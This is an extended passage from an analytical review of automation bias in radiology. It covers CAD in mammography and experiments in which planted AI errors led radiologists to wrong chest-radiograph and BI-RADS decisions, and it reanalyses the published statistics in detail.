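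In about 13.5% of the recalls of women with cancer, the reader had marked a part of the breast away from the cancer on the same forms as the only suspicious area or the most suspicious one. There were 196 of these "false-target" recalls with CAD and 196 without it. Reader studies count such recalls as successes, but the follow-up tests may concentrate on the wrong spot. The share depends on where one expert placed the cancers and on how strictly the researchers matched the readers' marks to those locations. They warn that other criteria could raise or lower it.

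### American radiologists and unmarked cancers

Stephen Taplin's American experiment had a design similar to the UK trial's. According to Patient Care, 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without CAD, in sessions six months apart. Of the women, 114 had stayed free of cancer for two years, 114 had developed it within a year of the mammogram, and 113 had developed it between 13 and 24 months after. For cancers that appeared within a year, the radiologists' detection rate was 63.2% without CAD and 62% with it.

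Here too the average combined opposite effects. Alberdi and colleagues report that CAD improved sensitivity for visible cancers that it marked and reduced it for visible cancers that it did not mark. The radiologists also recalled fewer healthy women, sparing 30 in every thousand a further examination, according to Medical Xpress' *Technology can't replace doctors' judgment in reading mammograms* (2006). Taplin thought that the radiologists "may have been deferring to CAD". They had read the same lesions without CAD, so the experiment has the unaided baseline needed to assess this claim. A reader who is reassured by the absence of a mark will recall fewer healthy women and miss more unmarked cancers, so the two findings are also consistent with each other.

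Radiologists often dismissed the prompts that did appear. Robert Nishikawa of the University of Chicago asked eight radiologists to rate 300 cases, look at the prompts, and then rate the cases again. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade magazine, reported from a 2006 conference that they dismissed 70% of the correct prompts. They were twice as likely to reject a correct prompt if the cancer was visible in both views of the breast but the software had marked it in only one. Rejecting most prompts is understandable when nearly all of them are false, but it meant that readers could miss cancers by dismissing correct prompts as well as by trusting the absence of a prompt.

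### CAD in ordinary practice

Radiologists used CAD on very few American mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

The studies that supported CAD often used a read-first workflow in a working clinic. In *Screening mammograms (2006)*, radiologists judged 21,349 mammograms and found 105 cancers before looking at the prompts. The prompts then led them to recall 199 more women, eight of whom had cancer, which raised the number of cancers found by 7.6%. As in any read-first study, the initial count would be too low if the radiologists had searched less carefully because they expected prompts.

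Comparing clinics with and without CAD avoids that problem. *Study questions accuracy of breast CAD* (Diagnostic Imaging, 2007) describes such a comparison by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and his colleagues. It covered 222,135 women who had 429,345 mammograms at 43 facilities in Colorado, New Hampshire and Washington between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities adopted ImageChecker during that time. Their recall rate then rose from 10.1% to 13.2%, their specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and their biopsies rose by about 20%.

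Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women at these facilities developed cancer after CAD arrived, too few to tell the increase from chance. The number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms barely rose, from 4.15 before CAD to 4.20 after. The team estimated that for each additional woman whose cancer CAD helped to find, radiologists would recall 156 women without cancer and send 14 of them for a biopsy.

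Unlike Taplin's readers and those in the UK trial, these radiologists recalled more healthy women when they used CAD. They may have followed some false prompts, but they dismissed nearly all of them. CAD produced roughly 2,000 false prompts per 1,000 mammograms, so the 31 additional recalls amount to at most one for every 65 prompts. The study could not show whether CAD had marked the area that worried the radiologist in these cases, because it recorded only whether a facility used CAD in a given month. William Poller, a breast specialist in Pittsburgh, objected that the team had not separated experienced readers from inexperienced ones, who he said benefit more from CAD. The team had adjusted for years of experience, but that does not show whether CAD affects the two groups differently.

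Fenton, Abraham and colleagues later extended the work to 684,956 women and more than 1.6 million film mammograms from 1998 to 2006. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) wrote in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* that neither this study nor the first supported a benefit from CAD. They then repeated the comparison for digital mammography.

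Lehman and colleagues analysed 625,625 screening examinations of 323,973 women, read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities between 2003 and 2009. The radiologists used CAD for 495,818 of them. The researchers used linked cancer registries to identify women diagnosed with cancer within a year. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations either way. None of these differences was significant. Radiologists found more ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer that may never become invasive, with CAD than without it (1.2 against 0.9 per 1,000). Excluding each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results, so inexperience with the software does not explain them.

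### Radiologists who worked both ways

The study compared how 107 radiologists performed when they read some mammograms with CAD and others without it, often because they worked at more than one site. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD (95% interval 81.0 to 85.6) and 89.6% without it (86.0 to 93.1). The odds that they caught a cancer were about half as high with CAD (odds ratio 0.53, interval 0.29 to 0.97). Their specificity was 90.7% with CAD and 89.6% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

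Comparing each radiologist's readings with and without CAD rules out the possibility that better radiologists happened to work without it. But the two sets of mammograms came from different women. In the study as a whole, 34% of the examinations without CAD were of Asian or Pacific Islander women, compared with 7% of those with CAD. The researchers adjusted for race, age and time since the last mammogram, but could not rule out that radiologists used CAD more for difficult cases.

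The result is also based on fewer cancers than the size of the database suggests. These radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD. If cancer was as common in those mammograms as in the other examinations without CAD, they included about 225 cancers, and the radiologists missed about 23. A few more misses would have removed the statistical significance. Lehman and colleagues note that the result comes from a subgroup and needs cautious interpretation.

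Automation bias seems unlikely to account for the whole loss of 6.3 points. In *Screening mammograms*, the software marked 76% of the cancers. If the whole loss came from the other 24%, and correct prompts gave no help, radiologists would have had to lose about 26 points on the unmarked cancers, which is more than the gap in the 2004 experiments and about seven times the loss in the lesion-level analysis. A more sensitive product would leave fewer cancers unmarked, so the loss on those would have to be larger still. More likely, missing prompts explain some of the difference, and chance or differences between the women explain the rest.

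The clinic data cannot settle this, because neither Fenton nor Lehman knew which cancers the software had left unmarked or what the radiologists would have decided without it. Sensitivity in these studies also counts only cancers diagnosed within a year, so a cancer that the radiologist missed and that was diagnosed later counts as a true negative. The data can show whether radiologists as a group did better after buying the software, with any harm from deference, distraction or lost time included in the result.

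Lehman and colleagues concluded that CAD brought no established benefit to women and cost more than $400 million a year. *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* (The Hospitalist, 2015) summarised a commentary accompanying their paper, in which Fenton argued that Medicare should stop paying for CAD. These conclusions apply to the older software, whose false prompts outnumbered its true ones by hundreds to one. Lehman and colleagues thought that future software might be more useful if it helped radiologists decide what to do about lesions they had already found.

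## 2021 to 2023: false advice on chest radiographs

After 2015, radiologists increasingly used software that gives a verdict on an image, such as "abnormal" or the name of a disease, instead of only prompts. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) counts six AI systems for radiology approved by 2014 and another 141 approved between January 2020 and October 2022. Two experiments with chest radiographs measured how often doctors accept such a verdict when it is wrong. Neither used a real AI, and the researchers planted all the errors.

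### Advice from an invented AI or an invented colleague

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, asked 265 doctors in the United States and Canada to diagnose eight patients online. The doctors included 138 radiologists and 127 internal or emergency medicine physicians, who often look at chest radiographs but have less training in interpreting them. Some participants were still in specialist training, and more than two thirds of the radiologists were under 35.

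For each patient, the doctors saw the radiograph, a short medical history, and advice with written findings and a diagnosis. Each doctor received correct advice on six patients and wrong advice on two, assigned at random. The wrong diagnoses came with findings that supported them, and the team asked six radiologists to check that all the advice was plausible. Some doctors read that the advice came from "CHEST-AI", a deep-learning model, and the rest read that it came from "Dr. S. Johnson", an experienced radiologist. The researchers described both as performing as well as experts. The doctors rated the advice and then accepted the diagnosis, accepted it with a slight change, or rejected it and gave their own.

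Radiologists' accuracy was 40.1 percentage points higher with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other doctors' accuracy was 37.5 points higher. The accuracy levels behind these gaps can be calculated from the shares of doctors who rejected both, one or neither of their two wrong diagnoses.

| | 138 radiologists | 127 other doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with right advice | about 90% | about 75% |
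| Correct with wrong advice | about 50% | about 38% |
| Followed both wrong diagnoses | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Rejected both wrong diagnoses | 28.3% | 17.3% |

The gaps are almost the same size, but the two groups behaved differently. Radiologists accepted about 90% of the right diagnoses and 50% of the wrong ones. The other doctors accepted 75% and 62%, so they could barely tell good advice from bad. The gap doesn't show this difference because it mostly reflects how readily people agree. A doctor who accepted 70% of all diagnoses without looking at the images would also have a 40-point gap, with 70% correct on patients with right advice and 30% on those with wrong advice.

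The scoring behind the 50% figure was also lenient towards the radiologists, because Gaube and colleagues counted any rejection of a wrong diagnosis as a correct answer, even if the doctor replaced it with another wrong one.

Gaube and colleagues call the doctors who followed both wrong diagnoses "susceptible" and those who rejected both "critical". With only two wrong diagnoses per person, chance may explain most of the difference between the two groups. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of rejecting each wrong diagnosis, a quarter would follow both and a quarter would reject both, which is close to what happened. No personal characteristic the team measured, including years of experience, predicted who would be susceptible.

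### Radiologists rated the AI lower and followed it anyway

The doctors rated the advice on a seven-point scale, and their ratings were averaged across questions about agreement, usefulness, trust and whether they would consult the source again. Radiologists rated wrong advice about one point lower than right advice, while the other doctors rated it 0.4 points lower. Radiologists also rated advice about half a point lower when it carried the AI label, but the other doctors' ratings did not differ significantly by label.

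The label had no significant effect on the accuracy of either group. Radiologists who thought less of the AI's advice were just as likely to accept it. Similarly, mammogram readers who distrusted CAD still showed automation bias. The chest radiograph result is hard to call automation bias in a strict sense, because advice attributed to an invented colleague had the same influence as advice attributed to an invented AI. Gaube and colleagues suggest that doctors anchor on a diagnosis they see at the start and then look for features that fit it.

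A persuasive rationale may add to automation bias. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports on an experiment from Seoul in which a large language model gave readers of chest images a suggestion and its rationale. A good rationale helped readers accept correct advice but could also lead them to rely on wrong suggestions. The team thought expertise might protect against this.

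No doctor in the 2021 experiment diagnosed the patients without advice. Gaube and colleagues compared the AI with a human adviser instead, because doctors already ask colleagues for opinions and because checking a diagnosis is a different task from making one. Without an unaided baseline, the 40-point gap doesn't measure how many of the errors the wrong advice caused. The gap was large on the cases that tested known blind spots, such as the area behind the heart and the tops of the lungs, but doctors also miss disease there without advice.

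### A sham AI with twelve planted errors

Bernstein and colleagues included the missing baseline but had far fewer readers. Six radiologists at one American hospital, with one to 14 years of experience, each judged the same 90 chest radiographs in four sessions between September 2020 and January 2022. The sessions were at least a month apart, and almost four months on average. Half of the images showed a single lung cancer, confirmed by CT and biopsy. The other half came from patients whose CT scans had shown no nodule or mass. For each image, the radiologist said whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

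The radiologists believed they were helping to evaluate several AI programs, with a different one in each session after the first. In fact, one of the researchers, Michael Atalay, had chosen every result, and the results were the same in each of those sessions. They were right for 78 images and wrong for 12, with four cancers labelled "normal" and eight healthy patients labelled "abnormal". The experimenter truthfully said that each program had an area under the ROC curve above 0.85. That area is the chance that a system scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Such a statement probably matters, because *High Accuracy AI Improves Lung Cancer Detection*, from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that readers in another Seoul experiment changed their decisions more often when the AI helping them was highly accurate.

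The first session had no AI. In the other three, the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of the image, and the experimenter also read it aloud. The sessions differed in these ways:

- **Result deleted:** the experimenter said that the company deletes the AI's result, so in clinical use it would not stay in the patient's file.
- **Result kept:** the experimenter said that the study would keep both the AI's result and the radiologist's answer, and that in clinical use the result would stay in the file.
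- **Result kept, with a box:** the radiologists heard the same, and each image labelled "abnormal" also had a thin white box around the suspicious area. On the eight healthy patients with a wrong result, the box enclosed a spot where crowded vessels or overlapping shadows could pass for disease.

One radiologist did not fully believe the cover story and had not noticed the difference between kept and deleted results, so the researchers excluded that person. The table gives the error rates of the other five. The error rates for correct results are calculated from the shares of correct answers in the paper's supplement.

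| Error | No AI | Result deleted | Result kept | Kept, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancer, AI wrongly "normal" (4 images) | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% | 20.7% |
| Unneeded CT, AI wrongly "abnormal" (8 images) | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% | 80.5% |
| Missed cancer, AI correctly "abnormal" (41 images) | 11.7% | 5.3% | 4.9% | 2.2% |
| Unneeded CT, AI correctly "normal" (37 images) | 22.7% | 9.3% | 10.3% | 9.3% |

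Wrong results increased errors in every condition. All of the increases were statistically significant except the rise in unneeded CT scans with a box, which just missed the threshold (p = 0.052). On the eight healthy patients, the radiologists were right about 49% of the time when reading alone and 14% of the time with a wrong result on file, so at least seven in ten of their right answers must have become wrong. On the four cancers, the same calculation gives at least three in ten.

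The radiologists felt no less sure of these answers. Their average confidence on the four cancers was 4.3 without AI and 4.4 to 4.6 with the wrong result.

The sham AI still helped the radiologists overall. Combining the four rows gives an accuracy over all 90 images of about 81% without AI and between 84% and 87% with it. The sham AI's own results were right 87% of the time.

### How firm the main result is

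The session without AI always came first, so the radiologists were seeing the images for the second, third or fourth time whenever they had an AI result. This order can't easily explain why missed cancers and unneeded CT scans both became more common where the AI was wrong and less common where it was right. The radiologists might have become more cautious over time, or better at these 90 images, but either change should have affected all the images in roughly the same way. Remembering the images would probably have weakened the effect, because people who remember their first answer tend to repeat it.

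The choice of images is a bigger problem for the four cancers. According to Bernstein and colleagues' supplement, Atalay looked for images to pair with wrong results among those the radiologists had judged relatively well in the first session. He then picked cancers that were small or subtle, so that "normal" would be believable. The radiologists missed only 2.7% of these in the first session, compared with 11.7% of the other cancers. That low rate was probably partly luck, so they would have missed more on a second reading even without a wrong result. If the true miss rate for the four cancers was nearer 12%, wrong results raised it by 9 to 21 points, rather than the 18 to 30 points in the table.

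Bernstein and colleagues think the selection worked in the opposite direction. They argue that radiologists are harder to mislead on images they judge well, so wrong advice would do more damage in practice. Both effects may be present, and the experiment can't separate them.

In the first session, the radiologists wanted unneeded CT scans 51% of the time for the eight healthy patients with planted errors, more than twice the rate for the other healthy patients. These images had not looked unusually easy, so luck is a poor explanation for the later rise to more than 80%. That rise is the firmest evidence of deference in the experiment, though the confidence interval for the 51% runs from 19% to 82%.

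### What a kept record may change

Keeping a record of the AI's result should not affect what a radiologist sees in the image, but it could affect what she decides to do about it. If the file shows that an AI called the image abnormal, and she sends the patient home with what turns out to be cancer, a lawyer could find the disagreement. Ordering a CT scan is legally safer for her, even if she thinks the shadow is harmless. Disagreeing is less risky when the AI calls an image normal, because an unneeded scan is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit. If so, keeping a record should mainly increase unneeded scans.

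The results fit this only loosely. Keeping the result raised unneeded scans from 80.5% to 86.0% (p = 0.03). Missed cancers rose slightly more, from 26.7% to 33.0%, but that change was not significant (p = 0.13). The radiologists faced no legal risk in the experiment, as Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge, but they may have been avoiding embarrassment. They had heard that two colleagues would evaluate their performance, and the sample evaluation sheet listed the AI's answers beside theirs only when the results were "kept".

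Later work makes the legal worry look reasonable. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Bernstein's group with more than 1,300 participants, who judged radiologists more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI had found it. Bernstein's co-author Grayson Baird described the incentive in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Penn State reports that mock jurors were more lenient when they knew the AI's error rates.

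*Radiologist burnout* reports that some hospitals keep AI findings permanently with the images. But radiologists' worry about disagreeing with the AI may fade with use. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, a British evaluation of chest radiograph software, some radiologists were slightly wary of doing so at first but soon became comfortable overriding the software.

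### What a box may change

Without a box, "abnormal" applies to the whole radiograph, and a reader who looks long enough may well find something to justify it. A box marks the spot to check, so she can reject the result if that spot is only where vessels cross. This should reduce unneeded scans. The rate fell from 86.0% to 80.5% with a box, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.19), and the rate was also 80.5% without a box when the result was deleted.

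The significant improvement was in missed cancers, which fell from 33.0% to 20.7% (p = 0.04). This is odd because the AI had labelled the four images in question "normal", so they had no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other images saved the radiologists effort, which they could then spend searching the images without boxes. A simpler explanation is that the session with boxes always came last, so the radiologists were seeing these subtle cancers for the fourth time.

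The differences between the three AI conditions also depend on a few answers. Five radiologists each reading four cancer cases make 20 readings per session, so a fall of 12 points is two or three readings. The same radiologists each reading eight healthy patients make 40, so the 5.5-point difference between kept and deleted results is about two readings. These counts are approximate because the published rates are estimates from a statistical model. Three changed answers would all go in the same direction by chance one time in four. The p-values of 0.03 and 0.04 therefore depend heavily on the model's assumptions and should be treated as a reason to run a larger experiment.

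Other experiments give little evidence that the box protects against wrong advice. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave doctors only right advice, with or without marks on the image. The marks helped internal and emergency medicine doctors, but the gain for radiologists was not significant. RSNA also reported an experiment that included wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, doctors were correct 23.6% of the time if the AI pointed to a part of the image and 26.1% if it gave a more general explanation. Pointing to the area helped only when the advice was right.

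### What the two experiments establish together

Bernstein and colleagues tested only five radiologists but measured a baseline, which Gaube and colleagues did not. Gaube and colleagues' larger experiment makes it unlikely that those five were unusually easy to mislead, and the baseline shows that at least part of the harm comes from the advice and not from hard images. Trained radiologists who believed that a system was about as good as an expert made errors with it that they would not have made alone. The same year, an experiment in Cologne found a similar loss of accuracy with mammograms.

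Neither experiment shows how many patients this would harm. A quarter of the advice was wrong in one experiment and 13% of the results were wrong in the other, on images that the researchers had chosen. The radiologists in Bernstein's experiment had no lateral view or medical history, either of which might have exposed a wrong result. In both experiments the advice was available from the start, so they don't show what happens when radiologists first commit to their own answer. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports a later experiment that recorded answers before and after AI feedback. Wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students.

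Experiments with planted errors also do not show how readers respond to the mistakes of real products, and research on chest radiographs has been slow to address this question. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026) tested emergency physicians only on images that the AI had judged correctly, and left realistic AI errors to future work.

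## 2023: wrong BI-RADS categories in the Cologne experiment

Thomas Dratsch of University Hospital Cologne and his colleagues used a similar method on mammograms, again with an invented AI and planted errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assigned BI-RADS categories while the supposed AI suggested one for each image. Choosing a category is harder than deciding whether someone needs a CT scan, because a reader can be wrong in several ways.

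### Ten right suggestions, then twelve wrong ones

The team divided the radiologists into three groups by experience. The table takes group sizes from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), years of experience from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023), and time spent on mammography from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

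| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of radiologists | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| Average experience | 2.8 years | 5.4 years | 15.2 years |
| Average experience with mammography | 5 months | 13 months | 129.6 months (almost 11 years) |

The "moderately experienced" radiologists had only about a year of practice with mammograms, and the inexperienced group had zero to two months, according to *Incorrect AI Advice May Affect Accuracy of Mammogram Readings* (2023). The experiment's evidence on whether experts follow wrong advice therefore comes only from the five very experienced readers.

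The mammograms dated from 2017 to 2019. Readers loaded each one into a program that appeared to evaluate it but contained no working AI. The program then displayed a result with a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the image that readers could turn off.

The first 10 mammograms, which Dratsch and colleagues call a training set, all came with the right category. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) writes that these mammograms served to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40 mammograms, 28 came with the right category and 12 with a wrong one.

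### Results in the three groups

The table shows how often readers gave the correct category, with the standard deviation between readers in brackets.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% (11.7) | 19.8% (14.0) | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% (10.1) | 24.8% (11.6) | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% (4.2) | 45.5% (9.1) | 36.8 points |

The gap was statistically significant in every group. When the AI was wrong, the inexperienced readers did about as well as random guessing among the five categories. The very experienced readers were right more than twice as often, but they were still wrong more than half the time.

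Dratsch and colleagues also report effect sizes (r) of 0.93, 0.96 and 0.97. The largest is for the very experienced readers, who had the smallest gap but also had similar scores within their group. This kind of effect size depends on how much the readers in a group differ from one another as well as on the size of the gap, so r is a poor guide to which group the AI influenced most.

### Degree of bias

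The percentage of correct categories treats all errors alike, whether too high or too low. The researchers also calculated a "degree of bias", which is higher the more a reader follows the AI's suggestions. When the AI suggested too high a category, this score averaged 4.0 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for moderately experienced ones and 1.2 for very experienced ones. The inexperienced readers' score was significantly higher than that of the moderately experienced (p = 0.044) and very experienced readers (p = 0.009).

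The score is presumably the total number of categories by which a reader was wrong over several mammograms, so it is more useful for comparing the groups than for measuring harm to patients. It can't be an average per mammogram, because the largest possible shift, from 1 to 5, is four categories, and some inexperienced readers must have scored above their group's average of 4.0.

Following a suggestion that is too high may send a healthy woman for a biopsy, and following one that is too low may leave a cancer untreated until the next examination. The abstract reports a difference between the experience groups only for suggestions that were too high, possibly because a reader needs confidence to overrule a warning. Someone who has seen thousands of harmless cysts and calcifications can identify a spot, while a beginner may only be able to say that it looks harmless.

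### Confidence and trust in the AI

Readers rated the AI's accuracy and their confidence in their own categories. Inexperienced readers were less confident than both other groups. According to Diagnostic Imaging, their median rating was nine out of 10 for the AI's accuracy and two out of 10 for their own skill at assigning categories. Dratsch and colleagues suggest that low confidence may have made these readers more vulnerable to wrong suggestions.

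A high opinion of the AI was reasonable at the beginning. If a reader has no idea how accurate a system is and then sees it get ten cases out of ten right, Laplace's rule of succession, (successes + 1) / (trials + 2), gives a 11/12 or 92% chance that the next suggestion is right. This assumes that she can recognise the ten suggestions as right, which someone with a few months of practice can do only in part. By the end the AI had been right on 38 of 50 mammograms, or 76%, so a rating of nine out of ten was probably too generous.

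RSNA also reports that the average time per mammogram, measured over successive batches of ten, decreased over the experiment among both inexperienced and experienced readers. Either growing reliance on the AI or growing familiarity with a new program could explain the decrease.

These measures don't show why a reader chose the category the AI suggested. She may have copied it, or looked again and persuaded herself that it was right. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents explained why they changed a category after seeing AI output. Their reasons were split fairly evenly between overlooking something the AI pointed out, trusting the AI over their own first judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When only their confidence changed, the usual reason was trust in the AI.

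### No reading without the AI

The main weakness of the Cologne experiment is that nobody read the mammograms without the AI. Diagnostic Imaging reports that Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged this. The experiment by Gaube and colleagues also had no unaided baseline.

Experienced radiologists scored 82.3% when the AI suggested the correct category and 45.5% when it suggested a wrong one. Their accuracy without AI is unknown, so the 36.8-point gap could come mostly from the help of correct suggestions or mostly from the harm of wrong ones. RSNA wrote that they "saw their accuracy fall from 82% to 45.5%", which sounds like a comparison with their normal accuracy.

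The similar scores in the second column of the results table suggest that correct suggestions helped. Radiologists with five months of mammography experience scored 79.7%, almost the same as those with nearly 11 years. The groups' scores would probably have differed more if the radiologists had relied only on their own skill.

A simple model gives an idea of what the missing figures might be. Suppose a reader copies the AI's category on a fixed share *f* of the mammograms. On the others she gives her own answer, which is correct with probability *u*. Her chance of being correct is then:

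- f + (1 − f)u when the AI is right
- (1 − f)u when the AI is wrong

The gap between the two equals *f*. Dividing the second by 1 − f gives *u*, her accuracy without the AI.

| | Share copied (f) | Accuracy without the AI (u) |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 60% | 49% |
| Moderately experienced | 57% | 57% |
| Very experienced | 37% | 72% |

If this were correct, wrong suggestions would have lowered the very experienced readers' accuracy by about 26 percentage points, and right ones would have raised it by about 10.

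However, the model assumes that readers copy the AI equally often on easy and hard images, and they probably copy it more when they are unsure. If the very experienced readers would have been right only half the time on the mammograms where they copied, their accuracy without the AI would be about 64%, and wrong suggestions would have lowered it by about 18 points. The data are consistent with an accuracy without the AI anywhere from 45.5% to 82.3%, provided that the two sets of images were equally hard, right suggestions never did harm and wrong ones never helped. An accuracy of 45.5% would mean that the wrong suggestions did no harm.

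AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a later experiment in which researchers tested mammogram readers with and without AI.

### Would such an AI help very experienced readers?

Even if the wrong suggestions did a lot of damage, the AI could still be useful overall. If it is wrong on a share *e* of mammograms, the accuracy of the very experienced readers is:

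accuracy = (1 − e) × 82.3% + e × 45.5%

In the second part of the experiment the AI was wrong 30% of the time, so the very experienced radiologists' overall accuracy was about 71% (57.6% from cases where the AI was right plus 13.7% from cases where it was wrong). If the AI were wrong 5% of the time, their overall accuracy would be about 80% (78.2% + 2.3%).

Whether 71% or 80% is an improvement depends on how well the same readers would do alone. The table shows the comparison for three possible levels of performance alone.

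| Accuracy without the AI | Effect if the AI is wrong 30% of the time | Effect if the AI is wrong 5% of the time | Error rate at which the AI stops helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +11 points | +20 points | 61% |
| 70% | +1 point | +10 points | 33% |
| 80% | −9 points | About 0 | 6% |

The published results are consistent with the very experienced readers scoring either 60% or 80% without AI. If they would have scored 60%, even the bad AI in the experiment helped them considerably. If they would have scored 80%, it harmed them considerably, and an AI with a 5% error rate would barely be worth using.

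By the same arithmetic, the inexperienced readers would score about 62% and the moderately experienced ones about 64% when the AI is wrong 30% of the time. Both groups would score 70% if they copied every suggestion. Their low scores on the 12 wrong suggestions therefore don't prove that they relied on the AI too much, at least if the aim is to get as many categories right as possible. They may have overruled it in the wrong cases.

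The calculation for a 5% error rate assumes that readers would respond to rare errors as they do to frequent ones. They would probably trust a more accurate AI more and follow its errors more often, but this would hardly change their average accuracy. Even if the very experienced readers gave the wrong category every time the AI was wrong, their overall accuracy would still be about 78%.

An AI could therefore mislead experts every time it made an error and still lower their average by only two points. The average also counts all errors equally, so rating a cancer as category 2 lowers it no more than rating a harmless cyst as category 1. If an AI's errors were mostly on cancers, a small drop in the average could mean many missed cancers.

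### Other limits of the experiment

The AI's suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, which probably strengthened the effect. Readers who meet an error early may start checking more carefully. In practice, radiologists also tend to meet long runs of correct suggestions, because cancer is rare and most mammograms are easy to classify as normal. A run of ten is short compared with what a radiologist would see in a week with a good product. The opening run is therefore a less serious objection to the experiment than the AI's error rate on the later mammograms.

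Sánchez writes that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 far exceeds the error rate of systems in clinical use. This is probably true of the errors that matter most, false negatives, where the AI calls a mammogram with cancer normal. The systematic review *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* covers seven studies with 447,676 screening examinations. The pooled proportion of false negatives was only 0.02% to 0.12%, mainly because cancer is rare.

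False positives were much more common. With the product Transpara, the pooled proportion of false positives was about 11% when the threshold for calling a mammogram suspicious was high and 72% when it was low. Whether 30% is unrealistic therefore depends on which errors one counts and where a clinic sets the threshold. These numbers are not directly comparable with the Cologne experiment, because the review counts mammograms wrongly called positive or negative, while the experiment counted wrong BI-RADS categories.

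Scoring answers by exact category also makes it harder to tell what the results mean for patients. Categories 1 and 2 both mean that there is no sign of cancer, so confusing them rarely affects what happens to the woman. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), an experiment with radiology residents, avoided this problem by grouping categories 1 and 2 together and categories 4 and 5 together, with category 3 on its own. A resident's answer was correct if it fell in the same group as the true category. A wrong answer counted as automation bias only if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion.

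Scored this way, the Cologne radiologists might have done better with wrong suggestions, though how much better depends on which wrong categories the AI suggested. Suggesting 2 for a true 1 would do little harm, but suggesting 2 for a true 4 could delay a cancer diagnosis. The exact category is also partly a matter of judgement. A biopsy can show whether a woman has cancer, but not whether a benign-looking spot should have been a 2 or a 3.

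The expert results come from only five people. Each saw about a dozen wrong suggestions, and together they gave about 27 correct answers out of roughly 60. A standard deviation of 9.1 points between five readers gives a 95% confidence interval for their average of about 34% to 57%. Even the top of this interval is far below 82.3%, so the gap is real for readers like these on these mammograms. The interval doesn't account for the choice of mammograms, and a different dozen might have been easier or harder.

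Each radiologist read a set of 50 mammograms, so the ones with wrong suggestions were different from the ones with right suggestions. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026), a review for sonographers, incorrectly describes accuracy as collapsing even though the images were identical. Harder images could explain part of the gaps in accuracy, but they are unlikely to explain all of a gap of 37 to 60 points.

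Sánchez says the experiment has strong internal validity because it compared each reader with herself and separated the readers by experience. This is true for measuring how the suggestions influenced readers' answers, but not for measuring any loss compared with reading alone. He also notes that the readings had no consequences for patients. He concludes that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but gives no estimate of how large the effect would be in routine screening. He classes the result as a "signal", his term for a finding that rests on a single study or on a design that leaves other explanations open.

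### The authors' case and the editorial

Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance* quotes the researchers, who write that radiologists would ideally benefit when the AI makes a better suggestion and ignore it when it is wrong, and so produce better reports than they would alone. The researchers worry that once radiologists trust the AI, they may "stop critically engaging with the AI results and start mindlessly following them".

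Dratsch told RSNA that the team had expected wrong suggestions to influence less experienced radiologists in particular, and was surprised that they also affected very experienced ones. He thought automation bias might become a concern in screening because the work is so repetitive and standardised. The experiment supports the finding about experienced radiologists better than the concern about repetitive work. It had 50 mammograms and an unrealistic share of AI errors, so it could not test the effect of monotony over months of normal images.

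Others have cited the result with varying caution. Brady and colleagues wrote that even the most experienced readers had shown automation bias, but noted that the setting was experimental.

Dratsch proposed three safeguards: showing the AI's confidence in each suggestion, teaching users how the system reaches its results, and making radiologists feel accountable for their decisions. Showing confidence would help if the AI were less confident when it was wrong, but highly confident errors could mislead readers even more. The Cologne readers already had a heatmap and still followed wrong suggestions. In a later experiment, heatmaps reduced but did not eliminate biased decisions, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*.

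Being accountable for whether the diagnosis was right would give a radiologist a reason to check, but having to answer for every disagreement with the AI could push her to agree with it, as Bernstein's experiment with kept records suggested.

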